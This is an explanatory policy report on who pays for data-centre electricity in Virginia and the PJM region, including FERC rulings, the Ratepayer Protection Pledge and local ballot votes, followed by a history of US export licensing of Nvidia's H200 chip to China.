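The largest customers' returns had been weakest on transmission, which the SCC took up in summer 2026. Dominion was spreading the cost of new lines across all its customer classes, including households, according to a news report on the Governor of Virginia's website. At the July hearing, SCC attorney Andrew Major said that new large customers would benefit from "glaring cross-class subsidization" whichever formula the commission chose (DiGangi, 2026, *Virginia SCC weighs Dominion data center transmission cost allocation*).

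On 31 July, the commission approved an amended formula for sharing about $1.5 billion of transmission costs. A typical household's bill will rise by $0.94 a month instead of the $2.90 that Dominion first proposed, according to Utility Dive's *Dominion ordered to directly assign some transmission costs to data centers* (2026). The new calculation accounts for the 85% minimum for GS-5 customers, as States Newsroom's *SCC orders Dominion to develop tariff to assign more transmission costs* (2026) explains.

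The commission also told Dominion to draft a policy under which large customers pay for their own connections. The policy will cover substations and lines that Dominion builds only because of a particular new or expanding customer, according to TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links*. Amazon and Google had asked for such payments to be voluntary, but the commission made them mandatory. It gave Dominion 90 days, until late October, to file the policy for approval.

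Regional lines are a harder case because no single data centre makes one necessary, although data centres' combined demand may. Valley Link, a planned 115-mile line, would carry more power to many data centres and other customers in northern Virginia. The SCC has said it may consider charging the cost of such lines to the GS-5 class as a whole. Governor Abigail Spanberger expects the July order to save Virginians hundreds of millions of dollars, but the savings will depend on how the commission defines a direct connection and whether it also charges the class for regional lines.

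### Load growth and retail prices across the United States

During the 2026 midterm campaign, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called data centres a "massive force to reduce the price of electricity", while many candidates' advertisements claimed the opposite (McDonald (2026), in *Data Centers and Electricity Prices*). A study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle (2025) supports Wright's view. It compared changes in electricity use and retail prices across US states between 2019 and 2024, using regression to separate the effect of load growth from other influences.

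Electricity prices fell after inflation in the states where demand grew fastest and generally rose in those where it shrank, according to the American Public Power Association. R Street's *Study brings light to heated discussion over rising electricity bills* reports that each 10% increase in a state's consumption was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kWh lower. An effect of this size is plausible. If fixed costs account for 6.6 cents of the price per kWh, spreading them over 10% more sales saves 0.6 cents, provided that the utility does not have to build anything new.

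The study does not establish that load growth caused the lower prices, because data centres may choose states where power is cheap. Researchers at EPRI tried to correct for this in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) by using an instrumental variable, a statistical technique that relies on a source of data-centre growth unrelated to other causes of price changes. They found that doubling a state's data-centre capacity lowered residential prices by 3.5% between 2015 and 2024. The reduction took time to appear and was larger for households than for other customers.

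Other studies from 2026 find small increases:

- A working paper from MIT estimates that data centres raised US residential rates by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026).
- Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania estimate that data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised residential prices by $1.70 per MWh at the utilities they studied, and industrial prices by $5.40 (Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*). A household using 1,000 kWh a month would pay $1.70 more.
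- A Georgia Tech paper finds a small average increase after a county gets its first data centre, according to E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026).

The Rutgers Policy Lab (2026) found "weak, mixed, and small" effects on household bills near data centres. It notes that utilities usually spread costs across their whole territory, so households far from a data centre may pay as much for it as those nearby. Comparing the two groups would then show little difference even if both were paying more.

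Cornell researchers instead asked who paid for grid investment that data centres had made necessary. They estimated that it cost $8.25 billion in 2025 on four large US grids, and that data centres paid 38% of this (Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026)). Residents paid most of the other $5.13 billion, with lower-income rural households paying a disproportionate share (CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers* (2026)). Divided among all US households, the $5.13 billion would be about $39 each for the year, but the cost is concentrated in the areas those grids serve.

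### Other reasons for higher prices

The average US household paid 18.31 cents per kWh in July 2026, according to a preliminary figure from the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) that EconoTimes cites. EIA's annual average for households rose 27%, from about 13 cents in 2019 to 16.5 cents in 2024. Consumer prices rose by about 23% over the same period, so households were paying slightly more in real terms even before the latest increases. Prices rose less for businesses, and the average price for all customers roughly kept pace with inflation.

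Spending on transmission and distribution has been the fastest-growing part of electricity bills, according to earlier Berkeley Lab work that R Street cites. Much of that money replaces old equipment or protects lines from storms and wildfires, and utilities would have spent it even without data centres. Fuel costs vary with the price of natural gas, which has affected Dominion's customers. A Columbia University review, *The effects of load growth on electricity prices in the United States*, finds that average prices rose faster than inflation in 2025 for reasons that differed by region, and that load growth alone does not explain the increase.

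### Why the national studies and PJM can both be right

The Berkeley Lab and EPRI studies both stop in 2024, before PJM's high capacity prices began in June 2025. Until then, much of the grid had spare capacity and gas was cheap, according to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates*. Those conditions resemble the second row of the example, in which a new customer lowers bills. PJM has since run short of power plants, so it is now closer to the third row.

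Comparisons between states can also miss shared costs. PJM's auction spreads the effect of a Virginia data centre across much of its region, so a household in New Jersey may pay for it too. If prices rise in both states, researchers cannot identify the cause from the difference between them. EPRI's researchers tested for effects on neighbouring states, but New Jersey does not border Virginia. E3 names PJM as the exception when it compares its findings with Berkeley Lab's.

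A national average can therefore change little while prices rise sharply in one region. *Processing Power*, a Federal Reserve working paper, estimates that existing data centres have raised US wholesale prices by 3–5% on average, and by much more where they are concentrated. If wholesale power makes up half of a household's bill, the average increase adds 1.5–2.5% to the bill, in line with the MIT estimate. Under the paper's high-use scenarios, wholesale prices could rise by 50% by 2028 if developers complete their proposed projects.

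Texas could see a similar change, although it has no capacity auction. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled 371 announced projects there, with total demand of 38.9 GW by 2030. In one representative case, the projects add 1.64 cents per kWh to residential costs, or $16.40 a month for a household using 1,000 kWh. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of this increase and transmission charges for the rest. Building gas plants near the data centres would cut the increase to 0.92 cents. Excluding data centres from the group that shares transmission costs would raise it to 1.87 cents, because they would no longer help pay for the existing grid.

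If Virginia's costs are split in a similar way, charging data centres for their own lines will deal with the smaller part of the problem. Retail rules can move more of Dominion's costs onto GS-5, but they can't lower the wholesale price that every customer in the region pays. Lowering that price would take more power plants, or data centres that use less electricity when supplies are short.

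## Rules to make data centres pay: the Ratepayer Protection Pledge and PJM's curtailment plan

In the voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026, seven technology companies promised the White House that they would pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their data centres need. In August PJM proposed a binding rule for its region that would require new data centres to either bring their own power supply or be the first to lose power in a shortage. The federal energy regulator, FERC, rejected most of that plan in October. PJM still intends to buy new power plants on data centres' behalf in spring 2027, under contracts lasting up to 15 years.

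### What the companies promised

President Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in his State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it on 4 March. They committed to build, buy or fund enough new generation to cover their data centres' demand and to pay for every grid upgrade needed to connect those centres, according to POWER Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and state governments, the Dallas Express reported. Anthropic did not sign, but two of the signatories own campuses it uses, Amazon in Indiana and xAI in Memphis.

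In July the White House extended the pledge to 55 utilities, 106 energy cooperatives, 28 data-centre developers and 23 governors, all Republicans, according to NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*. Dominion signed, but Virginia's Democratic governor did not.

The pledge's terms are legally enforceable only where a utility, a state commission or a grid operator writes similar terms into a contract or a tariff (the published rules and prices for service). Congress could make the pledge law, and in July the House Committee on Energy and Commerce unanimously passed a similar bill, the Missoula Current reported. Both chambers and the president would still have to approve it.

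Most of the evidence of compliance comes from the signatories. In the White House's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026), Indiana Michigan Power says signing reaffirmed the approach it was already taking, and Oklahoma Gas & Electric points to a tariff it had already proposed. If they are right, the pledge changed little at either company.

Some projects do fit the pledge's terms. SpaceXAI is paying for its own turbines, and on 19 November FERC authorised the Indiana utility NIPSCO to buy power for large customers from its sister company GenCo, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* (2026). But Amazon and Google, which had promised the White House that they would pay for their own grid connections, asked Virginia's regulator to keep those payments voluntary. They may still be willing to pay, but their request shows why a regulator would want to require it.

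An outsider checking compliance would have to match each data centre with the plants and lines its owner has paid for. The Energy Department has asked for part of this. It told FERC in October that continuously tracking whether projects open, shrink or fail would help assign the cost of new plants to the customers responsible, Howland reported in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026).

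### PJM's curtailment plan, step by step

PJM's plan came after months of pressure from the states. In January 2026 the governors of PJM's 13 states and the White House's National Energy Dominance Council issued a joint statement of principles. They called for an emergency purchase of new power plants with 15-year commitments and for a longer price cap, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

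The governors also wanted data centres without their own supply to cut their use in shortages. When PJM's staff dropped mandatory curtailment from their draft in June, the PJM Governors Collaborative (2026) urged them to reinstate it and warned of a "patchwork approach". PJM's members preferred a voluntary scheme, but the board concluded that it would not guarantee enough capacity to cover the shortfall (PJM, 2026). On 13 August PJM filed a mandatory version with FERC, called Interim Resource Adequacy Service (IRAS). It would have worked as follows:

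1. PJM would keep a registry of new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW. The registry would show where each one is and whether it has its own supply, according to E&E News' *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*.
2. Each customer could bring new capacity, receive credit for capacity that PJM bought in its separate purchase of new plants, or accept curtailment. PJM would count only newly accredited megawatts, so a data centre could not meet the requirement by signing a contract for the existing output of an old plant.
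3. PJM would leave demand without its own supply out of the capacity auction, because it would not need to buy capacity for customers it planned to curtail. The board had first wanted to keep this demand in, according to Chilsen (2026) of the Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group.
4. From June 2027, PJM would order these customers to cut their use when supplies ran short. It would do so before calling on other customers who are paid to reduce their use in emergencies.
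5. PJM would set the size of the cut in each zone of its grid. States and local utilities would then choose which data centres had to make it, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*.
6. The data centres could shut down equipment or switch to backup generators. PJM would pay them for the reduction, and states would decide which customers bore that cost.

The last step could have left households paying data centres to switch off. Chilsen notes that PJM said data centres may waive the payment and that companies that signed the pledge are obliged to do so. Households would have depended on that pledge for protection, but nobody can enforce it.

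### The choices for a 500 MW campus

Suppose a developer wants to open a campus in 2028 with a peak demand of 500 MW. For that year, PJM requires about 0.94 MW of accredited capacity for each megawatt of peak demand, so the campus needs about 470 MW.

PJM credits a gas turbine with slightly less than 80% of its rated output, so covering 470 MW would take about 600 MW of turbines. At $3,000 per kilowatt, the high end of recent estimates, those turbines would cost $1.8 billion. The campus itself would cost about $15 billion, at Epoch AI's rate of $30 billion per gigawatt.

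| Choice | Cost to the developer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bring new capacity | Up to $1.8 billion to build gas turbines, partly recovered by selling electricity | The plant opens years after the campus |
| Use PJM's purchase of new plants | About $95 million a year for 15 years, at PJM's maximum average price | The campus closes or shrinks before the contract ends |
| Accept curtailment | $0.3–1.9 million for each hour of complete shutdown | Shortages last longer than expected |

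With 50 hours of complete shutdown a year, the developer would lose between $17 million and $95 million. The lower figure is the cost of leaving the equipment idle, if its owner spreads the $15 billion price over five years. The higher figure is lost rent, assuming that the campus holds about 165,000 chips and rents out each one for the $11.50 an hour that Google agreed to pay SpaceX.

Curtailment would therefore be the cheapest choice for many developers if shortages were rare. At the higher rent, curtailment would cost as much as PJM's purchase after about 50 hours a year. If idle equipment were the only loss, the figure would be about 280 hours. Backup generators would reduce the loss further. The campus would probably also avoid the ordinary capacity charge, about $59 million a year for 500 MW at $325 per megawatt-day.

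If one campus had chosen curtailment, the latest auction would not have produced lower household bills. PJM was 6,831 MW short, so removing the campus's 470 MW would have left the price at the cap. The price could fall only if many data centres left the auction together, as in the market monitor's reruns. Even then, the campuses would push up energy prices by using electricity whenever they were not curtailed.

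### How a data centre can use less power

Data centres use electricity unusually steadily, but some of their work can wait. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can pause a run and resume it later. They cannot delay a chatbot's answer like this, though they can send some requests to another campus if it has spare chips. Batteries like those at xAI's Memphis campuses can cover a brief cut in grid power.

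The fastest way to take a large campus off the grid is to start its backup generators. PJM already has limited authority to order this. On 1 September 2026 the Energy Department let it order backup generators to run as a last resort, just before or during the most serious level of grid emergency, according to DOE's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). PJM had asked for similar authority for a few days in early summer. IRAS would have called on data centres much earlier in a shortage, while PJM still had other options.

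Running the generators more often would be bad for the data centre's neighbours, because most of the generators burn diesel and stand close to them. It is also hard to predict how often PJM would need the generators. At a FERC conference in October, PJM's Christopher Pilong said that data centres' nearly constant demand makes it harder to keep the grid reliable in spring and autumn (PJM, 2026). Owners usually take power plants out of service for maintenance in those seasons. A developer who expected curtailment only on the hottest and coldest days could be underestimating it.

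### Buying new plants for 15 years

PJM's other proposal, the Reliability Backstop Procurement, is a one-time purchase of new capacity to fill the shortfall from the 2028/29 auction. It would offer owners of new plants contracts for up to 15 years, whereas the ordinary auction guarantees a price for only one year. PJM would pay up to $555 per megawatt-day on average, and it would buy less if data centres signed their own contracts for new supply first.

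That maximum is almost exactly the price at which PJM estimates the 2028/29 auction would have cleared without its cap, but only new plants would receive it. Buying the full 6,831 MW would cost at most $1.4 billion a year, or about $21 billion over 15 years. Lifting the cap for every plant would have cost more than nine times as much a year and added almost no capacity, so the backstop is a much cheaper way to pay for new plants if demand for them lasts.

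FERC accepted the plan on 29 September but suspended it for five months over how PJM would divide the cost, what collateral buyers would post and what they would owe if they left PJM. In October PJM submitted new terms (PJM, 2026). Bidding would run from 1 to 28 March 2027, with results on 10 May.

Under the new terms, PJM would first divide the cost among its zones according to each zone's expected growth in large loads between summer 2026 and 2028/29. It would then bill the companies that supply electricity in each zone, which would remain liable even if they left PJM. Those companies would recover the money from their customers under state rules. PJM said the plan's success depends on states protecting retail customers from cost shifts, as Howland reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026).

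Households are therefore protected only where their state has assigned the cost to data centres. Even Virginia's new contracts are a year shorter than the longest backstop contracts and guarantee only part of a data centre's payments for generation. If a data centre opened late or not at all, its zone would still have to pay for the plants PJM had bought for it.

The purchase may be much smaller. After utilities lowered their forecasts, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). That would cost about $130 million a year at the maximum price. If the estimate is right, most of the shortfall in the July auction came from demand that utilities no longer expected by November. A smaller purchase would limit what customers pay for new plants, but would not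 change the high price already set for 2028/29.

### What FERC allowed and what it refused

Both of PJM's proposals needed approval from FERC, which regulates wholesale power and interstate transmission. States regulate retail sales, decide where plants can be built and approve most customers' rates. A data centre usually buys its power at retail but is large enough to affect the wholesale market, so the boundary between federal and state authority is hard to draw.

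FERC first tested that boundary with data centres built beside power plants. On 18 December 2025 it found PJM's rules for these arrangements unjust and unreasonable because they were unclear and inconsistent. It ordered PJM to offer several kinds of transmission service:

- A data centre can take ordinary network service and pay its full cost.
- It can buy a fixed amount of firm service. A 1,000 MW campus beside a 900 MW plant could buy just 100 MW, in an example given by Mondaq. If the plant failed, automatic equipment would stop the campus from drawing more than that.
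- It can take non-firm service, which is available only when the lines have room and there is no emergency. PJM would not plan capacity for this demand, so the customer would pay no capacity charge, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.
- It can use an interim non-firm service while it waits for the upgrades needed for network service.

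The order also addressed netting, a practice in which PJM had let customers subtract the output of their own generators from their demand and pay grid charges only on the difference. FERC found that netting could shift costs to others when the customer was very large, according to Willkie (2026). A campus with its own plant still benefits from a grid that keeps voltage and frequency stable and can help restart the plant after a blackout. Commissioner David Rosner explained that such a campus must pay for at least those services unless it is completely disconnected.

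FERC revised parts of the order in June 2026. Commissioner Judy Chang agreed with the result but remained concerned that the new services might shift costs to other customers. PJM must report on the services' effects, and Chang (2026) said she was ready to consider further action if the reports showed that costs had shifted.

Also in June, FERC responded to the Energy Department's October 2025 request to speed up the connection of large loads to the grid. It ordered PJM and the other regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose new ones, but did not write a national rule and left the rulemaking open for other parts of the country, according to White & Case. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to fix the problems it had identified, Howland reported in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (2026).

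In its 9 October ruling on IRAS, FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load and its registry but rejected mandatory curtailment and the rules for bringing new capacity. The plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might discriminate unfairly between customers, as Howland reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026).

The December 2025 order had also given some data centres a weaker claim on the grid, but only if they chose limited transmission service in return for lower charges. IRAS would have imposed curtailment on retail customers who had not chosen it, which probably explains much of why FERC treated the two differently.

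PJM has since proposed another way to match data centres with power plants. In November it told FERC it wanted to study connection requests from both in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. That could shorten the wait for a connection and show which new plants could serve which data centres, but it would not by itself make a data centre pay for a plant.

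### Reliability, transmission costs and state authority

Developers have good reason to dislike a rule like IRAS. A new campus would lose power before an older one of the same size next door, even if both paid the same rates. Developers could bring new capacity instead, but that could mean waiting years for a plant, as Indiana Michigan Power is doing at Rockport.

PJM's reply on delay is convincing because IRAS would have let a data centre connect without new capacity and accept cuts "under specific, limited circumstances" (PJM, 2026). Without such a rule, developers may have to wait until the grid has enough capacity for everyone. The complaint about unequal treatment is harder to answer. New data centres account for most of the growth in demand, but during a shortage an old data centre uses just as much power. PJM would have treated new and existing customers differently because the existing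 ones had connected when supplies were sufficient.

Consumer advocates object that neither curtailment nor new power plants would cover the cost of transmission lines. In July, advocates from five states told FERC that its June order to PJM failed to address who pays for network upgrades, as Howland reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026). The pledge covers these upgrades, but a voluntary promise cannot settle how a utility divides the cost of a line that serves many customers. Virginia's regulator has also left that question open for regional lines.

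The governors asked PJM for mandatory curtailment, while a group of state legislators raised concerns about how its plans would affect state programmes. PJM replied that it had adjusted the plans to respect state policies and had taken account of a New Jersey law on reducing peak demand (PJM, 2026). FERC's decision leaves curtailment largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

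Under state control, each state has less reason than the region as a whole to make data centres cut their electricity use in shortages. If Virginia required such cuts, customers across PJM would benefit, but Virginia alone would risk losing investment to a neighbour with looser rules. This is a strong argument for a regional rule. To adopt one, PJM would need either a design that FERC considers within its powers or the agreement of 13 states and Washington, D.C.

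### Local votes against data centres

While regulators argued over who should pay, many towns voted on whether to allow construction. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states considered 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres, by a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

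These votes are strong evidence of local resistance but weaker evidence of national opinion, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. The pledge was eight months old by then and had not persuaded these voters. Even if every company kept its promise, the pledge would address only the first of the three complaints.

A local ban can keep turbines and construction out of a town, but it offers little protection from higher bills if developers build elsewhere in PJM, as JLARC warned about Virginia.

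## The H200: how a chip was barred from China, licensed and withdrawn

Chinese AI developers have more trouble getting chips than electricity, because US export controls have kept Nvidia's best products from them since 2022. One of those products is the H200, which Nvidia began shipping in 2024. The US government barred its sale to China until January 2026, then licensed the sale of almost 580,000 to Chinese companies. The Chinese government let in only a small fraction of them, and Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that it had stopped shipping them.

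### The controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS published its first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. It gave mainly military reasons, saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to make military decisions faster. It also cited human rights abuses. The controls apply to civilian buyers too. The same chip can train a chatbot or simulate a warhead, and a seller abroad has little means of checking how the buyer uses it.

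Some supporters of the controls have a broader aim. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes the goal as maximising the US lead in AI. On this view, the controls work by making it hard for Chinese developers to get enough chips to build or run models at scale.

The 2022 rule required a licence for any chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more and also scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. AI chips can usually perform twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, which gives them the same score at either precision.

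Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, only just reached both limits. Nvidia responded with two versions for China, the A800 and H800, whose links ran at only 400 GB/s. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could sell the H800 to China without one, even though it did AI arithmetic as fast as an H100.

On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on links. It also set lower TPP limits for chips with a high performance density, meaning TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. Without these, a buyer could have replaced one large chip with several small ones, each below 4,800. For data-centre chips the limits are:

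| TPP | Performance density at which a chip needs a licence |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 to 4,799 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,399 | 3.2 or more |
| Below 1,600 | No limit |

### Why the H200 needed a licence and the H20 did not

The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more memory and faster access to it. Nvidia rates it at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. That is 3.3 times the top limit, so the chip's density doesn't matter.

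After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed the H20 for China by cutting down the same processor. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,368. Its processor measures about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9. A chip with that density needs a licence once its TPP reaches 2,400, and the H20 falls 32 short.

The H20 was better at inference than its TPP suggests, because inference depends heavily on memory bandwidth, which the 2023 rule did not limit. The H20 can read 4,000 GB/s from memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100 and 4,800 for the H200. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's processing power but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. It was therefore a much bigger improvement for a Chinese company that wanted to train a large model than for one that mostly used models to answer users' questions.

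### The H20 stopped and allowed again

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20, or any other chip with similar memory or link speeds, to China. The administration cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use, according to Game Industry Library (2025).

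The administration reversed itself in July and said it would grant licences. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from these sales, as reported in Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*. The payment's legal basis was uncertain. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call.

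Fortune (2025) reported that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the following quarter if geopolitical issues eased. Instead, Chinese regulators questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. By November 2025, Nvidia had made only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales.

Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, that autumn. On 8 December he announced that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25% share. He had declined to allow the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip designed for China. McGuire points out that allowing the H200 instead was less cautious on one measure, because it has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A would have had. The H200 also contains a type of HBM that US companies may not sell to China by itself.

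### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. Exporters still needed a licence, but officials would now decide case by case on applications for chips below two performance limits. Previously, they had applied a presumption of denial, which in practice meant refusing almost everyone. An exporter that met every condition could still be refused.

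A chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The table applies these limits and the 2023 limits to the manufacturers' published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Below the 2023 limits | Below the 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,000 GB/s | No | Yes |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | No | Yes |
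| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | No | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No | No |

BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of eligible chips. The MI325X is within half a percent of the TPP limit, so BIS probably set the limit to allow it.

The exporter also has to certify several things about the sale:

- The exports will not delay any US customer's order, or take factory capacity away from chips of similar or better quality for US users.
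- The exporter's total shipments of that chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of its shipments to US customers since the chip's launch, measured by TPP.
- No military, intelligence or weapons-related user will receive the chips or have remote access to them.
- The buyer screens its own customers. The exporter has to describe the buyer's screening and physical security, and list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places.
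- A US laboratory with no financial interest in the sale will test a sample from each shipment, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated.

The 50% condition limits which chips can be sold to China as well as how many. A chip designed only for China, such as Nvidia's H20, has no US shipments to count, so its allowance under this policy would be zero. The allowance for an older chip also stops growing once American customers switch to newer models.

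The supply condition covers the factories that make processors but omits memory, one of the scarcest parts in 2026. Each H200 carries six stacks of HBM, so the 580,000 H200s that BIS licensed would need about 3.5 million stacks, not far below the 4.4 million in the Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle.

To enforce the ban on military use, BIS relies on information that originally comes from the buyer. It reserves the right to check the certificates by any method, but American officials cannot easily inspect a data centre in China. Before 2026 they could refuse the licence. The new policy therefore accepts somewhat less certainty about who uses the chips in return for the benefits of selling them.

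### Why the chips had to pass through the United States

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the January policy covers only exports from the United States. Officials still presume denial if the same chip goes to China from anywhere else. Nvidia therefore had to route chips bound for China through the United States, where the laboratory tested them and the government charged a 25% tariff on eligible imports.

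Routing the chips through the United States let the government collect its share of the revenue as an import tariff, which is easier to defend in court. The US Constitution allows tariffs on imports but forbids taxes on exports, which had made the earlier plan to take 15% of H20 sales look legally doubtful. Kress later reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales in one quarter. If customs valued those chips at their selling price, the tariff on them was about $600 million.

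### Beijing's limits on imports

By May 2026 Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's BIS, told Congress on 14 July that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Kessler's statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

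The Chinese government was now holding up sales that the US government had allowed. It wanted to reduce the country's reliance on American technology, even though its companies were short of computing power. In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. For inference, Beijing wanted them to use Chinese processors first. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a report by The Information that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips.

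The split between training and inference makes sense if the aim is to build up a domestic industry. Chinese chips are weakest in training. Inference is easier to divide among slower chips and gives Chinese manufacturers a large market in which to improve.

Deliveries began in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing was issuing import licences case by case, so a chip now needed permission from both governments. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

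Ten thousand chips are not many for a frontier developer. The H200 calculates no faster than the H100, so a company with 10,000 H200s would need about two years for a training run the size of Grok 4's, even if it used 8-bit numbers.

### How many chips were in Hong Kong?

In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, whose story AsiaOne carried. That many chips would have roughly 40% of the compute Epoch AI attributed to Colossus 2 later that month. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw 840 MW. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* noted that Hong Kong could not power the chips Beijing wanted to keep there.

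The number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At around $30,000 a chip, that is 80,000 chips. In the previous quarter, the first H200 shipments made up less than 1% of $89 billion in data-centre revenue, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). At the same price, that adds fewer than 30,000 chips. Even at half that price, the two quarters' sales would cover only about 220,000.

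The $30,000 is an assumption, but the available prices support it. In late October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, on the unofficial market in mainland China. A year earlier it had cost about a third as much, or $37,000 per chip including the rest of the server.

Nvidia or a distributor may still have owned most of the stockpile and not yet recorded a sale. Some of the chips may have reached Hong Kong without a licence, or Reuters's sources may have been wrong about the number. The total is also suspiciously close to the number of H200s that BIS had licensed, and exporters would have had to ship almost the whole allowance within four months of Kessler's testimony. The revenue figures are the better guide to how many chips Chinese companies had bought.

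On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released Commerce Department records showing how many chips had been licensed. BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Mark (2026) reported in *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* that 579,868 of these were H200s. The table compares these figures with estimates of how many chips reached China.

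| | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to export (Nvidia and AMD) | 3.4 million |
| BIS licensed (Nvidia and AMD) | 879,868 |
| BIS licensed (H200 only) | 579,868 |
| Reported in Hong Kong in early November (H200) | about 600,000 |
| Beijing's reported ceiling (H200) | fewer than 200,000 |
| Nvidia sold in two quarters, at $30,000 each | at most 110,000 |
| Reported deliveries to several large companies (H200) | about 10,000 each |

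### Nvidia stops shipping

Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced on an earnings call on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not give a reason or say whether the decision was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The statement about shipments was new. The forecast alone would have meant little, because Nvidia had also assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China at the start of the financial year and then earned some.

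Politics probably played a large part in the withdrawal. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied Trump to allow the sales, had resigned as chief executive a week earlier while facing allegations that included an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. The day before the call, the US government issued new rules on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, mainly those they rent abroad. On the day of the call, Nvidia created a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

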